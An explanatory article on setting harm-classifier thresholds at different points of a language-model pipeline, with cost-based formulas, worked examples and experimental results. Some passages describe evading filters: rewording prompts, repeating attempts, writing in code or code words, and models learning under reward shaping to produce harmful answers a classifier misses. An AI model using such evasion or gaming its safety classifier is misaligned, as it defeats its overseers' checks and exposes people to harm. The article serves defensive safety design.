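# How a harm classifier's position in the pipeline changes the right error tradeoff

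## One classifier and four places to use it

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, usually from 0 to 1. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these classifiers to keep dangerous or abusive material out of what their models learn and write. People write a policy beforehand that defines what counts as harmful, so the same paragraph can be harmful under one company's policy and acceptable under another's.

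The classifier is often a language model too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to guard its Claude models, starting from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic had a language model generate sample texts of both kinds, then trained the classifiers on them. Other classifiers receive the policy as a question each time someone uses them. Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe, returns the probability that the answer to a developer's yes/no question is yes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses it with the question of whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society.

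### From a score to an action

A score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it. Usually, they choose a threshold, and the system acts on every text that scores at or above it. Google's beginner lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as its example. With a threshold of 0.5, emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the second does. The lesson warns against defaulting to 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when spam is very rare.

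A false positive is harmless material that the system treats as harmful. A false negative, or miss, is harmful material that it treats as harmless. Suppose 10,000 texts reach a classifier and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. At some threshold, the classifier flags 90 of the harmful texts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its false positive rate is then 1% (99 of 9,900) and its miss rate is 10% (10 of 100). This pair of error rates is the operating point. Recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, is 90%. Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is just under half (90 of 189).

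With a higher threshold, the classifier might flag only 60 harmful texts and 10 harmless ones, which lowers the false positive rate to about 0.1% and raises the miss rate to 40%. The classifier is as good as before, and only the operating point has moved. A higher threshold makes a filter more lenient, which is easy to get backwards. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), the "mild" filter mode replaces answers that score 0.5 or more and the "strict" mode replaces those that score 0.8 or more, so the strict mode replaces fewer.

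One score can also lead to several actions. TypeSafe's published recipe for guarding a chatbot, reproduced in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), starts review at a score of 0.35 and stronger action, such as blocking, at 0.70. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests a rule that blocks prompts scoring 0.9 or above and passes those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model answers, and the classifier scores the answer before the user sees it.

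### A text on growing a pathogen

Hospital laboratories grow disease-causing bacteria every day to find out what is making a patient ill, and biology students learn to do it in practical classes. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need related skills, so this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and dangerous applications. A page explaining how to grow such bacteria could be a harmless teaching handout or a detailed protocol for producing a dangerous strain in quantity. The two share most of their vocabulary, so a classifier can easily mistake either for the other.

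A harm classifier can check the page at four points, or placements: as a web document, as an answer the model writes during training, as part of a user's prompt, and as a draft answer to that user. The same kind of classifier can work at all four. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) distinguishes "online" use, while a system is live, from "offline" use, when developers prepare data or tune a model. The main difference it identifies is speed. A user is waiting for the online check, so a developer might run a small classifier there and a larger, slower one offline. But a large volume of data can require a small classifier offline too. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an effort at Anthropic to scan an entire training corpus. The most accurate classifier needed too much compute for this, so the researchers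 used a much smaller one, trained by the same constitutional method as the classifiers that guard the company's live conversations.

### The web document

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. A program feeds the model hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions of what comes next. Most of what the model learns about bacteria comes from this stage. Pretraining filtering removes flagged text before the stage begins. In the basic recipe, which Chen and colleagues followed, the developer scores every document, deletes those above a threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

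*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) screens documents with a blocklist before using a classifier. A document with two or more terms from the blocklist, which includes "pathogen", goes to the classifier, which keeps or drops it. Everything else stays in the corpus without further review. This arrangement is a cascade, in which one test screens everything and a better test, which takes more compute, checks only what the first one flags. Both versions of the example page would probably reach the classifier.

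A false positive here removes the handout from the corpus, so the model never trains on it. The pages that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed include an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19 and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. A miss leaves the dangerous protocol in the corpus, where the model may learn from it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) deliberately leans towards false positives. It scores each document in two ways and uses the higher score so that fewer unsafe documents get through, although it also names the over-censoring of informative text as a major challenge.

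Losing one handout seldom matters, because the web contains many like it. Errors matter more when a filter removes most of the pages on a subject. Rare material is a likely exception. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. If so, a few protocols that the filter misses could be enough to teach it.

Neither error is easy to undo. The developer can restore the handout to the corpus in minutes, but the existing model will not know its contents without more training. A user can partly make up for this by pasting the handout into a conversation, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use information supplied this way. Someone who already has the dangerous protocol could do the same with it. After a miss, the developer can try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, but Chen and colleagues note that doing this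 completely is hard with existing methods without damaging other abilities. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

### The answer scored in training

Later, developers train the model's behavior. In reinforcement learning, the model answers practice prompts, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Reward shaping includes the classifier's score in that reward.

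Suppose a practice prompt asks how to grow the bacterium, and the model writes something close to the handout. In Lee and colleagues' simplest set-up, an answer to a prompt from the harmful set earns 1 minus the probability of harm the classifier gives it. If the classifier wrongly gives this answer 0.4, the answer earns 0.6. This set-up has no threshold, so the reward varies with the size of the error. In a second version, an answer earns 1 if its score is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so the same mistaken 0.4 earns the full 1.

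OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a safety score of 1 means full compliance with the policy. A harmless and very useful answer might deserve 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If its safety score wrongly comes out at 0.4, the reward falls to 0.36. A bland answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a safety score of 1 gets 0.5, so training now favours the bland answer.

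A false positive at this placement therefore penalises a good answer, and a miss gives a high reward to a dangerous one. No user sees either answer, but the errors can give the model lasting habits. A single wrong reward among tens of thousands does very little, whereas a classifier that errs in the same direction on every microbiology prompt may teach the model to be vague about microbiology in general, or to give away too much. A developer who finds a bad habit can return to a saved copy of the model and repeat this stage with a better reward. That is much cheaper than a new round of pretraining, but by then people may have used the faulty model for months.

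### The user's prompt

The third placement, prompt rejection, applies when someone uses the finished model. The system scores each request before the model answers and refuses those at or above the threshold. A false positive means that a legitimate user is refused, such as the nursing student who wants to know how a laboratory grows the bacterium from a throat swab. If the operator has set up a fallback, a weaker model may answer the student instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework had triggered the company's biology safeguards. Researchers call it over-refusal when a system often declines requests it should have answered.

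A miss lets the dangerous request through to the model. That does not cause harm by itself, because the model may refuse or a later check may block the answer.

A prompt is hard to judge because it shows what someone asks but only hints at why. Yuan and colleagues compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other more bluntly. OpenAI's model o3, whose safety training centred on refusals, answered the first in full and refused the second. A separate classifier that sees only prompts has the same difficulty with the nursing student and the weapon-maker, who may use identical words.

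A wrongful refusal is fairly easy to repair. The operator can change the threshold the same day without retraining, and the student can look elsewhere or rephrase the question, though the weapon-maker can rephrase too.

### The draft answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a range of likely ones, so running the same prompt again tends to give a different text. Output regeneration uses this variation. The system scores a draft, discards it if the score is too high, and generates another.

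Here the classifier can judge what the user would receive. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, high enough for a simple filter to block it, while the model's answer scored 0.03. A false positive discards a harmless draft, so the student waits a little longer for another version, perhaps a vaguer one. If the classifier rejects every version, the student gets a refusal. A miss delivers the dangerous protocol to the person who asked for it, and changing the threshold later can't undo that. Redrawing also adds risk, because each new draft is another chance for the classifier to miss a harmful one.

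Many systems stop or replace a flagged answer without drawing a new one. The filter in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* substitutes a standard refusal. Sharma and colleagues' classifier updates its score at every token while the answer is appearing on the user's screen, and the system stops the stream as soon as the score passes the threshold. The system cannot then resume the answer or withdraw the words the user has already read.

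### What an error costs, who adapts, and who notices

The right operating point at each placement depends first on how much harm each type of error does and who bears it. A false positive in pretraining removes a little knowledge for everyone who later uses the model, while one at the prompt denies one person one answer. A miss may harm people who have never used the system, and the amount of harm depends on which other safeguards come afterwards. Decision theory provides a formula for calculating the threshold from the size of these harms, but the figures are often guesses.

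The consequences of errors also change when someone or something adapts to the classifier. Most web pages are written for reasons unrelated to an AI company's filter, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) notes that pretraining typically involves no active attack, although François and colleagues list the deliberate poisoning of web-scale training data as a possible attack. In reinforcement learning, the model adapts, and it can do so without any intention to deceive. If some harmful answers get low harm scores by mistake, they earn high rewards and become more common. Lee and colleagues are concerned with a particular form of this, in which the model comes to produce harmful answers that the classifier confidently gets wrong and a second, stronger judge never checks.

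People adapt to classifiers that check the prompt or the draft answer. TypeSafe publishes the questions in its recipe, so an attacker doesn't have to guess them. Users also try to evade an output classifier by having the model write in code. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block such requests, so each placement catches some of what the other misses.

The placements also differ in who notices a mistake and how soon. A refused user notices at once and may complain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledged that a new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, which programmers would have noticed in their daily work even if the company had not told them. A user who gets a second draft may notice only a short delay. When a filter wrongly removes a document from a training corpus, nobody outside the company sees it, and the developer may find out only by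 reading samples of what the filter removed. Misses are harder to observe at every placement, since a person who has obtained dangerous instructions has little reason to report it.

Theory can show how the best threshold moves as the severity of each type of error and the base rates change, but only for assumed values. An experiment can isolate the effect of one filter or reward, but it usually uses smaller models and test prompts that may not resemble real use. Companies' disclosures cover real traffic, although the companies choose what to publish. A case report can establish that a failure happened and how it came to light, but it gives little evidence of how often such failures occur.

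## Theory: how costs, base rates and adversaries set the threshold

People chose thresholds long before language models existed, for example to decide which card payments to refuse or which patients to test further. The usual method assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and takes the action with the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a standard account of this method for machine learning. The method gives a threshold for a harm classifier anywhere in the pipeline once someone supplies the cost of a false positive, the cost of a miss and the base rate.

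### The threshold rule

Let P be the probability that a text is harmful, given everything the classifier can detect in it. Flagging the text is a mistake if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − P) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Passing the text is a mistake if it is harmful, so the expected cost of passing is P × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is at least as good as passing when

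(1 − P) × C_FP ≤ P × C_FN

which rearranges to

P ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the system should flag anything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. A text just above 10% is probably harmless, but flagging it is still the better choice. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The familiar 50% cut-off is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

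Each cost measures how much worse a mistake is than the right decision about the same text. Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from different baselines. Suppose a developer counts stopping a dangerous request as a benefit of 1,000 and letting it through as a cost of 1,000. This counts the same harm twice, so the gap between the two decisions is 2,000 instead of 1,000, and the threshold comes out about half as high as it should be.

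P depends on the text and also on how common harmful texts are. Bayes' theorem separates the two. Let π be the base rate, and let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful texts get a given score than harmless texts do. Then P / (1 − P) = L × π / (1 − π), and the rule becomes

L ≥ C_FP(1 − π) / (C_FN × π).

The right-hand side is the required ratio, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the system acts. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example with five harmless cases for every harmful one. If both mistakes cost the same, the required ratio is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much, the ratio falls to 1/5, and the system should act even on some evidence that points mildly towards harmlessness. When harm is rare, doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss, as Ling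 and Sheng (2008) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

The first form of the rule works only if the classifier's score is a true probability for the texts it classifies in use. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the classifier scores a new prompt 0.9. In the training mix, that score means a 90% chance that the prompt is harmful. If only one in 10,000 live prompts is harmful, Elkan's formula for changed base rates puts the chance at about 0.09%. The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, so that harmful prompts in use resemble those in training.

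When a classifier ranks texts well but gives unreliable probabilities, a developer can try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost, a method Ling and Sheng call empirical thresholding. Many developers simply use 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their highest F1 scores at thresholds near 0.1. F1 is an average of precision and recall that doesn't account for the cost of each kind of mistake, so 0.1 may not be right for any given placement either.

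### One detector at four placements

A made-up detector shows how far the best threshold can move. Its scores run on an open scale instead of from 0 to 1. Harmless texts get scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, harmful texts follow one centred on 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The curves cross at 1.5, where a score is equally typical of either kind. At a score x, the likelihood ratio is e^(3x − 4.5), so the best threshold is

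1.5 + ln(required ratio) / 3.

The base rates and costs in the table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. The cost of a miss is given as a multiple of the cost of one false positive at the same placement. The "as a 0–1 score" column gives the same threshold for a version of the detector that reports probabilities and was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts.

| Placement | Base rate | Cost of a miss | Best threshold | As a 0–1 score | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision |
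|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filtering | 1% | 300 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Reward shaping | 50% | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93% |
| Prompt rejection | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.27 | 0.91 | 1.2% | 23% | 0.7% |
| One draft answer | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 17% | 2% | 0.06% |

For pretraining, the example assumes that losing one harmless page matters far less than missing a dangerous one. The required ratio is 99/300, or 0.33, so the filter deletes some pages whose scores are more typical of harmless text. It loses 13% of the harmless pages to catch 97% of the harmful ones.

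In reward shaping, the developer chooses the practice prompts and can include as many dangerous ones as seem useful, so in this example we assume that half of the answers are harmful. We also assume that penalising a good answer does as much damage as rewarding a bad one. Under these assumptions, the threshold is where the curves cross.

Harmful prompts are rare in live use, so the evidence must favor harm by about ten to one before a refusal is worthwhile, even though the example counts a miss as 1,000 wrongful refusals. In a million prompts, 100 would be harmful. At this threshold, the filter would stop 77 of them, miss 23 and refuse about 11,700 harmless prompts. Together, these errors would count as about 35,000 wrongful refusals. If the operator copied the threshold of 1.5 from the reward, the filter would stop 93 of the harmful prompts but refuse about 67,000 harmless ones, and the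 total would roughly double.

A miss on the draft answer does the same harm as a miss on the prompt, but a false positive does much less. In the example, a redraw is a fiftieth as bad as a refusal, which makes a miss 50,000 times as bad as a false positive and lowers the threshold a lot. These figures are for a single draft, and the calculation changes if the system draws repeatedly. They also assume that the base rate stays at 1 in 10,000. A model that declined nine in ten dangerous requests by itself would cut the rate among its drafts to about 1 in 100,000. The best operating point would then be about 4% false positives and 10% misses, so a safer model justifies a more lenient filter.

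The results depend heavily on how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a refusal. If a miss at the prompt were as bad as 100 refusals instead of 1,000, the best threshold would give 0.1% false positives and 51% misses. If it were as bad as 10,000, both rates would be 6.7%. Two people who agree about the detector, the traffic and the mathematics could therefore still disagree about whether the filter should stop half of the dangerous prompts or 93% of them.

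*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that predicts when users of a clinical chatbot will reject an answer. The researchers set its threshold differently for withholding answers and for showing warnings. For withholding answers, they chose a threshold at which 88% of the flags were correct, with only three false positives in the test set. For showing warnings, they chose lower thresholds that caught 94–99% of the rejected answers, since an unnecessary warning does less damage than a missing answer.

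### Why most flags can be wrong

In the prompt example, the detector flags only 1.2% of harmless prompts, but more than 99 of every 100 flags are mistakes because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. People often overlook this imbalance when they hear that a test is accurate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

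Axelsson then considers a computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. With the same false positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% of the attacks would still have 58% real alarms. When harm is very rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on the miss rate.

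The same arithmetic appears in *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for false references in academic papers. When 2% of references are false, only 4% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are correct. The paper adds that a benchmark's ranking of such tools holds at any base rate. This is true of a ranking by precision, because at any given base rate precision rises with the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. But a ranking by total cost can change, as Provost and Fawcett show. A tool that rarely raises a false alarm may be the best choice where harm is rare, while one that misses little may be better where harm is common or severe.

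Low precision does the most damage when people have to read the flags. Axelsson thinks that security staff would stop taking alarms seriously even if half of them were real. A system that refuses prompts automatically has no reviewers who might start ignoring its flags, and the rule already includes the harm to refused users. Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that an operator has chosen the wrong threshold for refusals, though the same threshold would be poor for sending conversations to human reviewers or suspending accounts.

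Base rates also differ between kinds of harm, so the same 1% failure rate can mean very different numbers of harmful answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying each model's failure rate in a category by how often that category occurs in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This leaves out severity, which a full calculation also needs. Requests about biological weapons are presumably far rarer than insults, but each miss could do far more damage, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both.

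### Several checks and many attempts

In a cascade, the system acts on a text only if every stage flags it. A harmless text has to fool all the stages, so false positive rates multiply. A harmful text escapes if any one stage misses it, so misses accumulate. Suppose the first classifier has a 10% false positive rate and a 2% miss rate, and the second has 5% for both. If their errors are independent, the cascade's false positive rate is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, and its miss rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. With n stages, where f is a stage's false positive rate and β its miss rate, the formulas are

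false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

miss rate = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₙ).

Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, used this structure to find faces in photographs. In their worked example, each of ten stages detects 99% of faces and wrongly accepts 30% of everything else. Together, the stages detect about 90% of faces, with a false positive rate of about six in a million. The first stage needs a low threshold because later stages can correct its false positives but cannot recover a harmful text that it fails to flag. The blocklist in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining filter has the same limitation.

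Independence is a strong assumption, because two text classifiers may both mistake the microbiology handout for a weapons protocol. If the classifiers in the example above shared as many mistakes as possible, the cascade's false positive rate would be 5% instead of 0.5%. Viola and Jones measure each stage's rates on the examples that reach it, which makes the multiplication exact without assuming independence. They observe that these examples are harder than average, so later stages have higher false positive rates than they would on ordinary images.

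By contrast, when an answer filter follows a prompt filter, either can block the request, so the miss rates multiply and the false positives accumulate. With the table's figures and independent errors, about 0.5% of harmful requests would pass both filters, and about 18% of harmless ones would trigger at least one. The operator could then relax the prompt filter, because a miss there does less harm when the answer filter is likely to catch it.

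An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt has the same chance β of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − β)^k.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show why tests that allow different numbers of attempts are hard to compare. With a miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success. The prompt filter in the table has a 23% miss rate, so an attacker who makes ten attempts would get through 93% of the time. The ten prompts have to be different, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score. Draft answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, so an attacker facing only an answer filter can resend the same request.

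Real attempts may succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better, but the average success rate rises more slowly when some requests are much harder to get through than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated attempts to make several leading models answer 159 harmful prompts. The formula fitted each prompt separately, but for most of the models the average success rate rose much more slowly because of a few very resistant prompts. Suppose half of all requests have a 0.2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average chance is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts the attackers succeed on 43% of requests instead of 63%.

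Such weaknesses can go undetected in a small test. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 independent attempts has a 37% chance of finding no misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses the same problem for models that answer billions of requests. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest estimates, because the maximum grows predictably with the number of queries. The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

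### When texts change in response to the filter

All these calculations assume that moving the threshold doesn't change the texts themselves, so the two bell curves stay fixed. Except in cases of deliberate poisoning, this is a fair approximation for web pages, because the people who write them hardly ever see the filter. A developer can therefore measure the scores on a sample of the corpus, choose a threshold and expect similar error rates on the rest.

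The approximation is much worse for people who want something from the system. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, then alters an input to get it accepted whenever acceptance is worth more than the alteration costs. In one example, a school admits children from homes with many books because those homes tend to produce good students. Parents can buy books they never read, which makes the number of books less predictive. A spammer faces a higher cost, since removing an email's link to malware defeats its purpose.

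Jury can allow for this gaming. Suppose every user of the prompt filter is willing to reword a request to lower its score by up to one point. If the operator lowers the threshold from 2.27 to 1.27, users whose original requests score between the two reword them and get through. The filter then blocks the same people it would block at 2.27 without gaming, so its error rates are the same, but about 9% of harmless users now have to rephrase their requests.

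If only the attackers reword, changing the threshold recovers very little of the loss, because harmful and harmless prompts have become harder to tell apart. At the old threshold, the miss rate rises from 23% to 61%. The best new threshold, 2.15, lowers it only to 56%, with 1.6% false positives, and the total cost is about twice what it was before the attackers adapted. The operator needs a classifier that recognises features an attacker can't remove without making the answer useless, just as a spammer can't remove the link.

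Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for choosing a classifier when the cost of changing an input has a simple form, roughly the difference in value between the old input and the new one. They tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It outperformed a standard classifier once they simulated even a small amount of gaming, although they invented the spammers' costs. With more general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a local optimum, one that no small change improves, is probably too hard to find efficiently in general. These hardness results concern the worst case when designing a whole classifier. Choosing one threshold for an existing score is much easier,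 provided the operator knows how far attackers can shift their scores.

Keeping the classifier secret helps only for a while, because details may leak and outsiders can learn a lot about it from which inputs it rejects. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) followed 94 users whose messages had been filtered by Roblox, a gaming platform. Many of them went on to probe the filter, split words over several lines or switch to code words, and refined whatever worked. Because the study selected users with a history of filtered messages, it shows that such adaptation happens but provides little evidence of how common it is.

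In reward shaping, the model adapts to the classifier. At the start of the example, the classifier misses 6.7% of harmful answers. If training suppresses the other 93.3% and reinforces the missed ones, most of the remaining harmful answers will be ones the classifier can't detect. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a model to avoid a filter often pushes its answers towards the filter's decision boundary, where mistakes are most likely.

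During training, the threshold rule can set the threshold too high. As harmful answers become rarer, the base rate falls and the rule gives a higher threshold. At a base rate of 5% with equal costs, the best threshold for a fixed set of answers would let through 30% of the harmful ones. Training would then reward those answers and make them common again. The rule counts each miss as a single event, but a miss during training also changes what the model will write next. A developer therefore has reason to set a lower threshold than the rule gives, or to check some of the highly rewarded answers with a different classifier.

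### Where the costs come from

Theory cannot determine the costs of errors. Ling and Sheng say that these costs may come from experts in the field, and that research on methods that use them usually takes them as known. Provost and Fawcett observe that people seldom know the costs or the base rates precisely, and that both change over time. Ball and Haupt, who study AI filters, don't know how deployers value safety against helpfulness, so they look for changes that improve one without worsening the other. This approach works without knowing the costs as long as such improvements exist, but it cannot determine how much of one to give up for the other.

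A mistake can also be worse on one text than on another. Elkan gives the example of a bank that loses the full amount of a fraudulent card payment it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. The bank also counts refusing a fraudulent payment as a $20 gain and refusing a legitimate one as a $20 loss. With these figures, it should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is at least about 2%. Similarly, a harm classifier could use a lower threshold for weapons than for insults, if someone specified how much worse it is to miss a text about weapons.

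The rule also adds up the harm from errors one text at a time, which fits prompt rejection better than pretraining. Wrongly refusing two students is about twice as bad as wrongly refusing one. But in pretraining, the harm from a false positive depends on how many similar pages the filter has already removed, and the table's fixed ratio of 300 does not account for this.

Some operators may prefer not to state how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful refusal. They can instead set the highest false positive rate they will accept and catch as much harm as possible within it, which Provost and Fawcett describe as the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The limit they choose still implies a relative weight for a miss. With the example detector and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a 1% limit on false positives is the best choice only if a miss is about 840 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and a 0.1% limit only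 if it is about 85 times as bad. An operator who knows the detector's error rates and the base rate can work out the weight implied by any threshold already in use, and then ask whether the people it affects would accept that weight.

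## Experiments that use the same classifier in several places

The worked example above put one imaginary detector in four places and changed only the base rates and how serious each kind of error was. In real experiments, researchers who move a classifier usually change something else too, such as the size of the model or what happens to flagged text, but four studies come close enough to a fair comparison to be useful. Two early ones deal with offensive language, and two from 2025 cover a wider range of harms.

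### Training data or live conversation

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried to make a chatbot less offensive. Their bot was a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, a Facebook model trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples. Their classifier, which sorted messages into safe and unsafe, was trained on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments and on 24,000 other examples, most of which people had written to fool earlier classifiers.

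In one set-up, the classifier checked every message from the user and every reply the bot drafted. If it flagged either, the system changed the subject, for instance by suggesting a chat about Cheetos. In another, the researchers ran the classifier over the training conversations and replaced the reply in each flagged exchange with a similar change of subject. The bot learned from these examples and then ran without a classifier.

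Human raters judged three bots' replies to 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot into saying something offensive. They accepted 55.0% of the replies from the unprotected bot, 75.6% from the bot with altered training data and 87.2% from the bot with the live classifier. Neither protected bot was significantly less engaging than the unprotected one.

In ordinary chat, the bot with the live classifier changed the subject in 2.6% of replies, while the retrained bot almost never did. Some of the live check's advantage may therefore come from being stricter. When Xu and colleagues trained a better classifier on about 5,000 provocative conversations, the live system's share of acceptable replies rose to 94.4%, and its subject changes in ordinary chat fell to 0.3% of replies.

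Altering the training data gave the researchers a control besides the classifier's threshold, a weight that set how often the altered exchanges came up in training. When they raised it from 0.1 to 1.5, the share of the bot's replies to Reddit conversations that changed the subject rose from 0.2% to 66.1%. The share of replies that an older classifier flagged fell from 7.5% to 0.9%. On a politer set of conversations, the bot hardly ever changed the subject at any weight.

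They also tried deleting flagged exchanges from the pretraining text of smaller models, which had 400 million parameters. This removed 30% of the text, and the older classifier then flagged 5.8% of the models' replies, down from 15.9%. Deleting everything by users who had more than 12% of their posts flagged removed 70% of the text, yet the older classifier still flagged 11.1% of replies. Apparently, much of the offensive text came from people who were usually inoffensive.

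Xu and colleagues did not run the provocation test on the smaller models, so these figures can't be used to rank deletion against the live check. They expected deletion to be weak against provocation, because a bot trained without examples of abuse hasn't learned how to answer it and may copy it. Their live classifier also screened messages and replies together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rejecting prompts from that of checking replies.

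Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared filtering the training data with redrawing the model's output. They scored web documents with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments. They then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cut-offs left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, although only 0.6% of the originals scored 0.5 or more. Jigsaw intends the scores as probabilities, so under the threshold rule a cut-off of 0.05 suits a developer who thinks keeping a toxic document is 19 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Welbl and colleagues give 0.7 to 0.9 as an advisable cut-off for content moderation.

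The output filter used a different classifier, built on the language model BERT, so that Perspective could evaluate the results. The system generated up to four continuations of a text and stopped at the first one that scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the lowest-scoring one, so it never refused.

In the main test, each model generated 25 continuations of each opening, and the researchers counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective. With toxic openings, this happened 87% of the time without a filter, 41% with the strictest data filter, 31% with the output filter and 8% with both. With harmless openings, the corresponding figures were 44%, 17%, 5% and 1%. The researchers used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the test, which should have favoured the data filter, but the output filter still did better.

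The strictest data filter also made the model less capable. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from distant context, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A model with less than a third as many parameters, trained on unfiltered text, scored 41.9%. People who read the outputs noticed almost no difference in fluency.

The damage was uneven across groups. Welbl and colleagues measured it by the model's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about actresses than for sentences about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. Perspective's scores probably explain part of this unevenness, since it scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned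 tweets. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) likewise found that detoxified models become worse at understanding and continuing African-American English.

With an output filter, the increases in loss were small and similar across groups. The researchers warn that this isn't reassuring, because even a strict output filter has little effect on loss. They prove that a filter that accepts at least a share ε of drafts can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. A filter that rejected 99% of drafts could therefore add only about 0.05 on a text of 100 tokens, while the strictest data filter added 0.17 even on the least toxic documents. An output filter could block nearly everything about one group and hardly change the loss, so the experiment doesn't show which placement is fairer.

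### Deleting, rewriting or tagging the same text

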